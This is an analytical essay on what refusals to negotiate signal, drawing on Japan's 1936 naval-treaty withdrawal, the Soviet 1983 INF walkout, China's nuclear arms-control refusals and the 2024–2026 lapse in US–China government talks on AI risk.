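Under the Washington naval treaty of 1922, Japan could keep three tons of battleship for every five that Britain or the United States kept. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the naval powers met in London in December 1935 to negotiate a replacement. Japan asked for a "common upper limit", the same maximum tonnage for every navy. A witness later told a US Senate committee, in a hearing reproduced on ibiblio, that this would in effect have scrapped the existing system and that the other powers could not accept it even as a basis for negotiation. The Japanese delegation withdrew on 15 January 1936.

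Japan's spokesman blamed the other powers' "adamant opposition" to equality, according to *Japan Withdraws*, a cable in Papers Past, New Zealand's digital newspaper archive. Admiral Nagano, Japan's delegate at the conference, had presented equal limits as a way to reach "as complete a state of non-aggression and non-menace as possible". A British commentary in the same archive replied that Japan kept its whole fleet in its own waters and was already impregnable there, while the United States had two coasts to protect and Britain had an empire. On this argument, equal fleets would have made Japan more secure than the other two. Hirota, the Japanese foreign minister, promised that Japan did not want to start a shipbuilding race.

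American officials disagreed about whether to believe him. Key Pittman, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, reportedly said that Japan had left in order to begin a naval race and that further efforts at limitation were futile. Norman Davis, the head of the American delegation, cabled his disagreement from London, and the State Department's chief of Far Eastern affairs wrote a memorandum disputing Davis the same day. The Office of the Historian's *List of Papers*, an index to American diplomatic documents from 1936, summarizes these exchanges. According to Papers Past's *Japan's Withdrawal*, people close to the conference in London mostly blamed the withdrawal on the Japanese delegation's narrow instructions, and nobody was much surprised.

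The Japanese government was divided over how to leave. The navy wanted the delegation out at once, while the foreign ministry didn't want the blame for a complete rupture. On 13 January the foreign minister told the American ambassador, Joseph Grew, that he had won the argument. One of the Japanese delegates said that Japan hoped to leave in the friendliest spirit possible. Grew thought the two ministries had the same goal and disagreed only about tactics. His distinction was useful because observers could easily have mistaken the foreign ministry's politeness for a sign that Japan's aims were modest.

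On 20 January, without waiting for his officials to agree, President Roosevelt asked for a treaty that kept the existing tonnage limits, with an escape clause in case Japan exceeded them. The clause would not have hurt the United States if Hirota was telling the truth, and would have freed it to build if he wasn't. The treaty signed on 25 March did not limit total tonnage. It limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but let its signatories go up to 16 if Japan would not agree to the limit.

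Outside government, the naval correspondent Hector Bywater concluded that after Japan's withdrawal the United States would inevitably complete its building programme and have the world's greatest navy by 1942 (Papers Past's *The Withdrawal*). A German newspaper expected Britain and the United States to draw closer in the Pacific. So even observers who drew no firm conclusion about Japan's motives expected its rivals to respond as if it were rearming.

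Italy also declined to sign in 1936. Its delegates privately told the Americans that their reasons were political, though they would give technical ones in public, and that they hoped to join later. Italy was much closer to agreement than Japan was, and by early 1937 it had accepted the 14-inch limit.

#### What Japan was building

In December 1936 the Japanese navy minister explained the new naval budget to representatives of the political parties. He said that the programme did not aim at parity in numbers, that the navy would keep its construction plans secret, and that publishing them would drag Japan into a competition it could not afford. *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* (Grew, 1936) reports that the naval attachés in Tokyo suspected he was hiding plans for one or more battleships of up to 50,000 tons, with guns of at least 16 inches. Such ships might make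 every existing battleship obsolete and so give Japan "qualitative parity" with larger fleets. The British ambassador added in confidence that Japan was testing 18-inch guns.

Grew also considered what Japan's silence implied. If Japan meant to keep to 14-inch guns, it had an obvious interest in telling the United States early, so that the Americans would do the same. Its silence was therefore some evidence that it planned to exceed that limit. Grew also saw a possible innocent explanation, which was that the government was in political trouble at home and could not risk appearing to yield to foreigners over the navy.

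In early 1937, Britain prepared to tell Japan that the other main naval powers, including Germany and the Soviet Union, had accepted the 14-inch gun limit, and that Japan had to decide whether to be the only one to oppose it (Office of the Historian's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*). Japan refused to accept the limit. Headings in the Office of the Historian's *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States, Japan, 1931–1941* record that it also rejected American, British and French proposals to exchange information about naval construction.

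These refusals were more informative than the withdrawal. Japan had said that it left the conference because it wanted equality, and it might have left for that reason even if it had no secret plans. But a 14-inch gun limit applied equally to everyone, so wanting equality was no reason to object to it. Japan's rivals therefore had better grounds to suspect that it wanted bigger guns.

In November 1937 Japan laid down the *Yamato*, the largest battleship any country ever built, at about 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns. Its designers had started work in 1934, over a year before Japan's delegation left London. Pittman was right that Japan was rearming, but he misjudged how. Japan could not outbuild the United States ship for ship, so it planned to build fewer, more powerful ships and relied on surprise. When it refused to accept limits, Japan was determined to escape the ratio but also aware of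 its industrial weakness.

This makes Hirota's promise hard to classify. The American embassy in Rome heard second-hand that an admiral had given his own government a similar assurance. Both men could have claimed that Japan was not racing in numbers, but their statements would still have misled anyone who relied on them. Even the attachés, the most suspicious observers, guessed too low.

### The Soviet walkout from Geneva

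In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a missile that could reach any capital in Western Europe. In response, the United States and its NATO allies prepared to station new American missiles in Europe and offered talks on missiles of that range, known as intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF). The talks began in November 1981. President Reagan proposed that neither side have any of these missiles, while the Soviet Union wanted to stop the American deployment without giving up its own missiles, according to *Paul Nitze and a Walk in the Woods* (2016), from ADST, an American archive of diplomatic oral history.

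On 26 October 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, threatened to end the talks if deployment of the missiles began on schedule. The West German parliament approved the deployment on 22 November. When the negotiators met the next day, the American, Paul Nitze, invited his counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, to make an opening statement, and Kvitsinsky read his closing remarks instead (Time's *A Soviet Walkout*). On 8 December the Soviets also ended a round of the separate START talks, on long-range nuclear weapons, without agreeing a date for the next one.

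Andropov's threat was strong by the standards theorists set for a believable commitment. He made it in public, tied it to a named event, and carried it out within a day. Carrying it out also deprived Moscow of something it wanted, because NATO planned to deploy its missiles over five years and only negotiation could have reduced their number. Yet Soviet determination did little to impress American officials.

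#### Pressure and defeat

Most of them thought the Soviet Union was trying to frighten Western voters. A senior official told Time that the Soviets "were betting heavily on fear" created by the movement against deployment. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, a cable from the American embassy in Moscow to Washington, made the same argument in more detail. The embassy expected Moscow to deny Reagan even the appearance of a productive relationship, so that Europeans, and then American voters in the 1984 election, would press him for concessions. Soviet specialists were already turning down appointments, and fewer Russians were coming to embassy functions.

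The diplomats also regarded the deployment as a Soviet defeat, so they read the walkout as both a sign of weakness and an attempt at pressure. They therefore warned that if Washington gloated, or announced that the Soviets had no choice but to return, Moscow would stay away longer to prove otherwise, and that coaxing the Soviets back would weaken Washington's negotiating position. The embassy recommended preparing new proposals, letting the Soviets know about them, and waiting.

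Other officials were too optimistic about how soon the Soviets would return. Some told Time that they could be back within a few months, since Moscow would expect better terms from a president campaigning for reelection than from one who had just won. But an agreement before the election would have helped Reagan win, which gave Soviet leaders a reason to stay away.

For a White House meeting in March 1984, the Central Intelligence Agency reviewed the Soviet Union's motives in arms control. *NSC Meeting on START, 27 March 1984* (CIA, 1984) describes a two-pronged Soviet strategy. The Soviets insisted they would not resume the INF talks until the American missiles left Europe. Meanwhile, they offered to make progress on chemical weapons and space weapons, kept discussing better crisis communications, and returned to the slow talks on troop cuts that NATO had proposed years earlier. A Soviet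 expert said Moscow would not have resumed the troop talks if they had been with the United States alone, presumably because a larger forum gave it a chance to divide the allies.

All this activity suggested that the Soviets were not indifferent, and that they wanted to punish Washington without looking like the side that had ended détente. When Reagan sent a retired general, Brent Scowcroft, to Moscow with a personal letter to the new leader, Konstantin Chernenko, no senior Soviet official would receive him. American officials could not remember a similar refusal.

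The CIA analysts also thought that the Soviets had trapped themselves by leaving, in what one set of talking points called a "political box". They would eventually have to soften their position if they wanted limits on American missiles. But they seemed to fear that any compromise before the United States moved would look like a retreat in the face of American rearmament. Mastro and Siegel found a similar fear of adverse inference among states at war, but the Soviets had created much of the problem themselves, because walking out made a return to the table more revealing.

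The CIA director received two competing sets of talking points for the meeting. One adviser thought an agreement was possible that year if Washington wanted one. The other, Fritz Ermarth, thought the Soviets were not ready to make real concessions. He predicted that if the United States held firm through 1984, the Soviets would become more flexible between 1985 and 1988, partly because a stronger leadership that was more likely to last might replace the ailing one.

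#### What the return did to the signal

In January 1985 the two foreign ministers met in Geneva. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, the American START negotiator recalled that the Soviets would now resume talks only if these also covered space weapons and the treaty limiting missile defences. New talks opened in March, almost sixteen months after the walkout. The American missiles were still in Europe, and the Soviets had dropped the condition they had repeated throughout 1984.

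By returning to the talks, the Soviet Union badly damaged the signal it had sent by walking out. It had carried out its threat to leave but not its threat to stay away, so a rival could reasonably have discounted its next precondition. Reagan had announced a programme to defend against missiles from space in 1983, and Moscow now gave up its demand about Europe while insisting on space, which indicated that space had become more important to it.

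In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles, which was close to what Reagan had proposed six years earlier. The sceptical CIA paper had therefore been right about the sequence of events, but it is much less certain that American firmness caused it. Andropov died in February 1984 and Chernenko in March 1985, and Mikhail Gorbachev, who signed the treaty, had his own reasons for wanting one.

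The Soviet attempt to put pressure on Europe failed. The Heritage Foundation's *Protecting U.S. Interests at the Geneva Umbrella Talks* argued that the walkout had damaged Moscow's prestige and slowly turned Western European opinion against it. As a conservative American think tank, the foundation was predisposed to that view, but the CIA also judged in March 1985 that the failure to stop the missiles had lowered Soviet hopes for public diplomacy.

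*Superpower Diplomacy*, a later history from American Foreign Relations, attributes the walkout more to paralysis in the Kremlin than to an aggressive plan. In its account, Soviet leaders had threatened to walk out, so once the West German parliament voted, they could not stay without destroying their credibility. American papers from the time give this possibility less weight, although the CIA admitted that it had little evidence about who wanted what in the Soviet leadership. If this history is right, Western officials saw a more deliberate strategy than there was, as the experiments on intentionality bias would predict.

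### China and nuclear talks

During Donald Trump's first term, the United States wanted China to join it and Russia in limiting nuclear weapons. China refused, saying its arsenal was far smaller than theirs. Before talks with Russia in Vienna in June 2020, American officials placed Chinese flags in front of empty chairs. The American envoy, Marshall Billingslea, published a photograph of the scene and accused Beijing of hiding a crash nuclear build-up.

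Everybody expected the absence shown in the photograph, because China had already said it would not come. The United States meant the photograph to make a standing Chinese policy look like a sudden failure to appear. The accusation in the caption deserves to be taken more seriously. In 2020 the Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 200s, and in 2021 outside researchers found fields of new missile silos in satellite photographs. *Donald Trump's Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China's Hands* (Feng, 2026) gives a current estimate of around 620 warheads and says the Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by the end of the decade. Billingslea was right about the build-up, but that doesn't establish that China stayed away to hide it.

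#### One meeting and no second

China and the United States discussed nuclear arms control in November 2023. The Americans proposed notifying each other of missile launches, setting up a crisis hotline and avoiding collisions and misunderstandings in space. Bonnie Jenkins, a senior American official, told the Senate that by May 2024 China had declined a second meeting and given no "substantive response". She said that China's nuclear build-up raised questions about its strategic goals, and promised more diplomatic pressure. Liang and Kuramitsu (2024), in *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*, note that other contacts were going fairly well. In May 2024 the two governments met to discuss the risks of AI, and their defence ministers spoke for the first time in 18 months.

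On 17 July 2024, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that China had decided to "hold off" further arms control consultations because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan. He said China would talk if Washington respected its "core interests". The State Department replied that linking arms control to the Taiwan sales made an arms race more likely.

The dates only partly fit this explanation. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) reports that the State Department approved electronics packages for Taiwan worth $300 million in December 2023 and $75 million in February 2024. In June it approved aircraft parts worth $300 million and then drones and loitering munitions worth $360 million. The June sales were the largest, but China had already turned down a second meeting by mid-May. The earlier sales may have caused the refusal, or China may have been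 reluctant all along and used the sales as a convenient public reason in July.

Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, suspects that Taiwan was not China's only reason for suspending the talks, citing the rest of Lin's statement and the disappointing results of earlier official and unofficial talks.

#### Calls and dialogues cut off in other quarrels

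Kimmel, a former American diplomat, says China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. The suspensions were much easier to recognise as punishment, because climate policy and crime had nothing to do with the visit. If China had objected to the content of one dialogue, it would have had no reason to stop the others in the same week. Kimmel adds that China also pulled back from contacts after NATO bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a Chinese jet collided with an American surveillance aircraft in 2001.

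In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to call his Chinese counterpart on the two militaries' crisis line, but the Chinese side did not connect the call. China's defence ministry later said the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

This complicates the earlier worked example, in which refusing a hotline suggested indifference. China did not answer an existing hotline during a confrontation it plainly cared about. Not answering showed anger effectively because Washington badly wanted a response. Observers therefore need to know whether the refusing state treats a channel as a safety device or as a favour to the other side.

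The United States has also suspended talks as punishment. It broke off its strategic stability dialogue with Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). This did not mean that Washington no longer cared about nuclear war, and a similar move by Beijing does not necessarily mean that either.

The suspension of July 2024 looks different from the one in 2022. China announced that it was stopping only the arms control consultations, soon after it had restored contact between defence ministers. It may have chosen the talks that Washington most wanted, as a narrower punishment, or the talks that it least wanted itself, and the announcement would have looked the same either way.

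#### After New START expired

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. China said the same day that it would not join nuclear talks "at this stage" (AFP's *China says it will not join nuclear talks 'at this stage'*, 2026). American officials treated this as concealment. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, complained that China's arsenal had no limits and "no transparency" (Naharnet's *US urges new three-way nuclear deal with Russia and China*). The administration also accused China of testing nuclear weapons in secret (Isachenkov and Keaten's *Trump administration accuses China of secret nuclear tests*, 2026).

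It is less clear what China had been refusing. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach* found no sign that the Trump administration had proposed two-way nuclear talks to Beijing since returning to office in 2025. Neither government mentioned the subject in its account of a call between Trump and Xi Jinping on 4 February. If Washington made no offer, rivals could learn little from China's absence from talks. Later that month, an American delegation planned to meet Chinese officials in Geneva (Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Delegation to Meet Chinese Counterparts in Geneva* (2026)).

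The American record in the same months would also look bad to an unfriendly observer. President Putin had offered to keep respecting New START's main limits while the two sides negotiated something new. Trump turned the offer down, and the secretary of state called for a "new era" of arms control that would include China (Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026)). Beijing could have concluded from the refusal that Washington was using China's absence as an excuse to escape limits on its own weapons. The refusal is also consistent with the reply Washington could give, that a limit on two countries makes less sense while a third is building quickly.

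The United States and China kept up quiet contacts. In September 2026 American officials said they had been talking to China about its arsenal and about an alleged ten-ton nuclear explosion in June 2020. CNN then reported that China had proposed visits to each other's weapons laboratories. Chinese officials denied the report to the Arms Control Association, according to its *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). If China had confirmed the proposal, observers would have had good evidence against concealment.

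On 19 November Xi, Trump and Putin met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They set no timetable, and the declaration did not mention negotiations to reduce arsenals, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Xi's statement left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. China may still be making that demand in private, since Trump had told Fox News that morning that the Chinese would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons.

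#### Behind, hiding or angry?

Kimmel thinks that China is racing towards nuclear parity because it doesn't want to negotiate controls "from 'behind'". This reading covers the whole period since 2019, and it fits both what China says about its smaller arsenal and the speed of its buildup. It also explains Shenzhen reasonably well, because a dialogue about risks doesn't lock in anyone's relative strength. But the three American proposals of November 2023 wouldn't have done so either, and China ignored them, so that refusal must have had some other cause as well.

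A wish for secrecy could explain a refusal to notify a rival of missile launches, since the notices reveal something about a testing programme. It is a weaker explanation for refusing a hotline, which gives away almost nothing. A country with few weapons also has more reason to be secretive, because it loses more if its rival learns where they are. China's secrecy could therefore be defensive, but an American official would have trouble telling it apart from preparation for something worse. The United States has yet to persuade others that the alleged test was a nuclear explosion.

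Punishment explains the suspensions of 2022 and the unanswered call, and it may explain why China announced its refusal in July 2024. It can't explain why China rejected three-way talks in 2019 and has kept rejecting them whether relations were good or bad. In Feng's variation on this explanation, Beijing uses the promise of talks, and the threat to leave them, to win changes in American policy. Lin's conditions fit this, although the arms sales to Taiwan he complained about don't seem to have stopped in response.

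The most likely explanation combines two of these: China has been reluctant to accept limits while its arsenal is small, and disputes over Taiwan have affected when and how loudly it refuses. An American official who blamed only Taiwan would have expected the talks to revive once tensions eased, and would have been wrong for most of the past seven years. Blaming only the arsenal would have led the official to miss the chance to hold the November 2023 meeting.

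### How accurate the inferences proved

| Refusal | What a rival or observer inferred | What later evidence showed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1936 | It left to start a naval race (Pittman) | Japan secretly built giant battleships but did not try to match American numbers | Right about rearmament, wrong about its form |
| Japan, 1936 | It did not leave to start a race (Davis) | Design of the *Yamato* had begun in 1934 | Mostly wrong |
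| Japan, late 1936 | Its silence about guns hid ships of up to 50,000 tons (attachés in Tokyo) | The *Yamato* was about 64,000 tons | Right, but too low |
| Soviet Union, 1983 | It wanted to frighten Western publics into demanding concessions | Soviet appeals to European leaders and peace movements in 1984 fit this, but a later history stresses paralysis in Moscow | Probably right, perhaps overstated |
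| Soviet Union, 1983 | It could be back within months | It returned after almost sixteen months | Wrong |
| Soviet Union, 1984 | It would become flexible after 1984 if the United States held firm | It returned with the American missiles in place and agreed to a treaty in 1987 | Right about the outcome, uncertain about the cause |
| China, 2020 | It was hiding a crash build-up (Billingslea) | Estimates of its stockpile roughly tripled by 2026 | Right about the build-up, unproven as the motive |
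| China, 2019–26 | It would not bargain from behind | It kept building and accepted only a dialogue about risks | Plausible, but doesn't explain the ignored proposals of 2023 |
| China, 2022–23 | It was punishing the United States over other quarrels | It cut several unrelated dialogues at once, and defence ministers were speaking again by May 2024 | Right |
| China, July 2024 | It was punishing arms sales to Taiwan | It had declined a second meeting before the largest sales | Partly right at best |

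## What did the gap in US–China AI talks from 2024 to 2026 signal?

China and the United States held their first government meeting on the risks of AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, then went 28 months without another. Neither government walked out or announced that it was refusing to talk. About eight months of the gap fell under President Biden and the other twenty under President Trump, so an explanation has to fit both administrations, which had very different views of AI.

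| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi agree that their experts should discuss AI risks |
| 14 May 2024 | The experts meet in Geneva |
| August 2024 | China says a second round will follow but gives no date |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi affirm that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump takes office |
| 13–15 May 2026 | Trump visits Beijing, and the two governments agree to new AI talks |
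| Late August 2026 | An account linked to China's state broadcaster sets conditions for "substantive" talks |
| About 20 September 2026 | Officials discuss AI during trade consultations in the United States |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Xi visits Washington, and the two governments agree to a regular AI dialogue and an incident channel |
| 16 November 2026 | The United States tightens its controls on AI chips |
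| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen |

### One meeting in Geneva

The experts met because Biden and Xi had agreed to the talks at a summit in Woodside, California, according to *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (Watson, 2024). Two technology specialists led the American delegation: Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology. Yang Tao, a diplomat who headed the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translated the ministry's account of the meeting.

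Yang brought officials from the ministries of science and industry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Their presence gave reason to doubt what an American might have concluded about Yang, that Beijing had sent him to manage relations with Washington and read out prepared positions. The American delegation came only from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Commerce housed the government's AI Safety Institute at the time, but it also writes the export controls that keep advanced chips out of China, so a Chinese observer could have been as suspicious of its presence as an American might have been of Yang's. Neither government listed its defence ministry, so probably nobody in the room could answer for either country's military AI.

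Both delegations used part of the meeting to complain. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", and the Chinese protested against American restrictions on their AI industry. The Chinese also said the UN should lead on AI governance. The two sides agreed that AI brought both opportunities and risks, but this agreement did not commit either of them to any action. Neither account mentions a proposed limit on AI systems.

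In August 2024 Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, visited Beijing, and the Chinese foreign ministry said afterwards that the two sides would hold a second round of AI talks. They had not held it by the time Biden left office in January 2025. The public statements don't show which side failed to agree to a date. China may have been reluctant, or either side may have preferred to wait for the American election that November.

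In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had suspended nuclear arms control consultations four months earlier over arms sales to Taiwan, so its acceptance of a statement on both nuclear weapons and AI suggests it was not indifferent to the subject. The leaders could make progress when their experts didn't because a one-sentence principle reveals nothing about either country's systems, whereas experts in a second round would have had to explain what their governments test for and how well the tests work.

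### Twenty months under Trump

The formal talks lapsed for the first year and a half of Trump's second term. Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 1*, describes the meeting the two governments were preparing in July 2026 as their first official AI dialogue under Trump. The two countries were in a trade war for part of the lapse. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum hosted by Stanford University, describes "dizzying" confrontations in the spring of 2025, followed by about six months of mutual de-escalation before the Beijing summit.

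At that summit, in May 2026, the governments agreed to start new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). They did so despite recent friction. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had written a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. The State Department had also sanctioned three Chinese firms over satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces, as Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported.

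Another four months passed before officials met. In late August the account linked to the state broadcaster made its demand about audits and disclosure. On 7 September a reporter asked about rumours of talks within weeks at the foreign ministry, which said only that the two sides were in communication about AI (邵 and 冯 (2026), in *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*). About two weeks later, officials discussed AI during the eighth round of trade consultations. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026).

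Nothing the two governments announced that month met the August demand. Either China had dropped it, or China didn't count the September exchange as substantive. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an October post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, supports the second explanation. In it, a person involved in the Chinese side of the negotiations says that time had been very short and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. Both sides had kept the September meeting light on substance, so China could attend without giving up its conditions.

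Responsibility for the talks had also moved within the Chinese government. The foreign ministry ran the Chinese side at Geneva, but in September 2026 the commerce ministry announced the AI exchange, describing it as the first under the trade consultation mechanism (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026)). On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told the reporter to ask the department responsible, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. She may have been dodging the question. But if her ministry had lost responsibility for the talks, part of the delay could have been administrative, and an American analyst would have been mistaken to look for a strategy behind it.

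Only two refusals in this record were clearly one-sided. China, or at least an account close to it, set a precondition in August 2026, and Trump rejected new restrictions on AI in September. Both governments were responsible for the longest silence, from January 2025 to May 2026. An American who reads that silence as Chinese reluctance has to explain why it doesn't equally show American reluctance.

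### What each side thought the other was doing

Kimmel's view that China won't negotiate over nuclear weapons "from 'behind'" could also be applied to AI. Bessent said in November 2026 that China's chip makers were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Being behind would explain a refusal to negotiate limits, but the Geneva talks were an exchange of views, and a second round would probably have been one too.

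Fear of exposure better explains a refusal of that sort of meeting. To persuade Americans that AI safety talks were worthwhile, former American officials told Chow that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. A Chinese official who read the same article would have had a fairly strong reason to decline the talks, or to send a diplomat who knew little. The scripted delegation that Americans might complain about could have been China's way of attending without giving Washington that insight.

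Stalling is harder to rule out, because both governments had a motive for it. China might have wanted time to catch up. But Bessent also said that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which hackers were using in cyberattacks. A government that expects to extend its lead also gains from delay. If both thought time was on their side, neither would have pushed hard for a date, and the result would have looked much like what happened between 2024 and 2026. In *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (*The Brussels Times*), García Herrero (2026) similarly concluded from the September summit that neither Washington nor Beijing intended to slow down.

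Chinese officials complained instead, as in the August post, that the United States used the language of safety to hold China back. The September agenda gave them some grounds. According to Li, it included intellectual property theft and the risks of open-source models as well as the most advanced systems. Theft is a commercial grievance, and an American proposal to restrict open models would hit Chinese companies hard because many of them publish their models. Bessent's remark about the American lead would also have sounded to a Chinese listener like an admission that safety and staying ahead were the same policy.

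The agreements of autumn 2026 count against the pretext theory, at least in its strong form. A channel for reporting AI incidents does nothing to keep China behind, and neither does a promise to keep humans involved in military decisions, which Bessent said had "nothing to do with competition". A United States that only wanted to contain China would have had little use for either, except perhaps as cover.

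### Were export controls the reason?

American chip controls can't by themselves explain why China attended the Geneva meeting in May 2024 and then stayed away. The United States introduced its main controls in October 2022 and tightened them a year later, so China knew about both when it agreed to the meeting. Still, China has protested against the controls at nearly every stage, and it may have regarded them as proof that Washington was negotiating in bad faith.

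Changes in the export controls might be better evidence of whether Beijing was holding out for relief. DigiChina's forum notes that by the time of the Beijing summit, the United States had eased its restrictions on some AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, and on trade in mid-range chips and equipment. China had suspended its own export controls on rare earths and other critical minerals until November 2026. New AI talks followed, as we would expect if Beijing had been waiting for the controls to ease.

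The events of November 2026 fit this explanation less well. On 16 November, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The same day, a reporter asked Mao Ning whether an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains would affect the coming summit. She criticised closed and exclusive groupings and said the two sides were in communication about the meeting (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). Three days later, Xi met Trump and called for closer coordination against the security risks of AI.

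If China had been treating AI talks as something to trade for chips, it would have had good reason to withdraw them that week. It didn't, so the link between talks and chips had evidently weakened. One possible reason is that China wanted the chips less. Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200, which he attributed to China's efforts to build its own supply. Another is that China was hosting that week's Asia-Pacific summit, which a quarrel with its most important guest would have spoiled. This second reason would apply to any subject and would last only until the summit ended. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes no one who thought the dispute was over, and it reports that analysts expected the new chip curbs to test the truce.

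### Does the timing fit the resilience model?

In Mastro and Siegel's resilience model, a vulnerable state becomes willing to talk once it has shown that it can withstand pressure, or once adding pressure would hurt its rival too much. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released the most famous demonstration of Chinese strength in AI, a reasoning model called R1 that came close to the best American ones at a much lower price. If R1 was the signal of resilience, Chinese officials should have been readier to talk soon afterwards, but the agreement to resume came almost sixteen months later. This isn't a clean test of the theory, because Trump took office the day R1 was released, and China had a new US government to deal with. DeepSeek had also trained R1 on Nvidia's chips, so the model showed that Chinese engineers were good but not that China could do without imports.

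Rare earths are a more promising candidate. China processes most of the world's supply, and American manufacturers depend on it. When Beijing restricted exports in 2025, it gave Washington a reason to hesitate before imposing new chip controls. In the model's terms, it raised the cost of escalating (ν). The order of events fits, since China restricted exports, the two governments reached a truce, and AI talks resumed some months into it. A contributor to DigiChina's forum counted the start of "institution-building efforts to address mutual vulnerabilities" among the summit's less noticed achievements. Such efforts are roughly what one would expect of two states that had each learned how much the other could hurt them.

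Two facts count against the model. First, China went to Geneva in May 2024, before it had shown either kind of strength, when the model implies it should have been most afraid of looking weak. Supporters could answer that Xi had already promised the meeting, so attending revealed nothing new. Second, Washington tightened the controls again in November 2026, although China was talking and the truce was still in force. If the threat to rare earths was what made talking safe, Washington should have shown restraint. However, the new restrictions followed a scandal involving Nvidia, so they may have had more to do with American politics than with anyone's estimate of China's resilience.

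A simpler explanation for the revival is that relations improved and AI talks came back along with everything else. During Xi's visit in September, the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). They extended the trade truce and negotiated over tariffs. By November, Xi could also point to results in fighting drugs, illegal migration and online fraud (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). The reverse happened in 2022, when China broke off several unrelated dialogues at once. The resilience model would have had much better support if AI talks had resumed alone, just after a breakthrough in Chinese chips.

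The simple explanation accounts for 2025 and 2026 but not for the second half of 2024, when relations were fairly stable, defence ministers were speaking again and the leaders met in Lima. Something more specific to AI, or to the American election calendar, must have delayed the second round of talks.

#### Politics at home

By the summer of 2026 American leaders also had more reason to be seen acting on AI. For weeks before the September summit, prominent people in technology and politics had called for stricter regulation, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). García Herrero cites a poll in which roughly two-thirds of Americans opposed building data centres. A dialogue with China let Trump respond to this mood without regulating any American company.

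This can't be why the talks resumed, since the governments had agreed to them in May. It might explain why an exchange at a trade meeting became, less than a week later, a named dialogue with an incident channel. A Chinese official who believed that explanation would have expected the US government's interest to fade when the public's did.

China's politics are harder to see. In October, Yuyuan Tantian, an account close to the state broadcaster, reported that the prospects for cooperation looked better than a few months before and that both sides were now willing. It had also spoken to Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who suggested that California could build trust with China first because Washington would move slowly. Such an account would be unlikely to publish this optimism if the leadership wanted to prepare people for a refusal. However, the optimism does not bind Beijing,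 which could drop it without embarrassment.

### Rejecting limits while discussing safeguards

At the White House on 25 September, Trump said he intended to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is" and named the Justice Department as the main guardrail. His government announced the dialogue and the incident channel the same day. Mills reported in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026) that Trump's trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments". ChinaTechNews reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that Trump was reluctant to add restrictions because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

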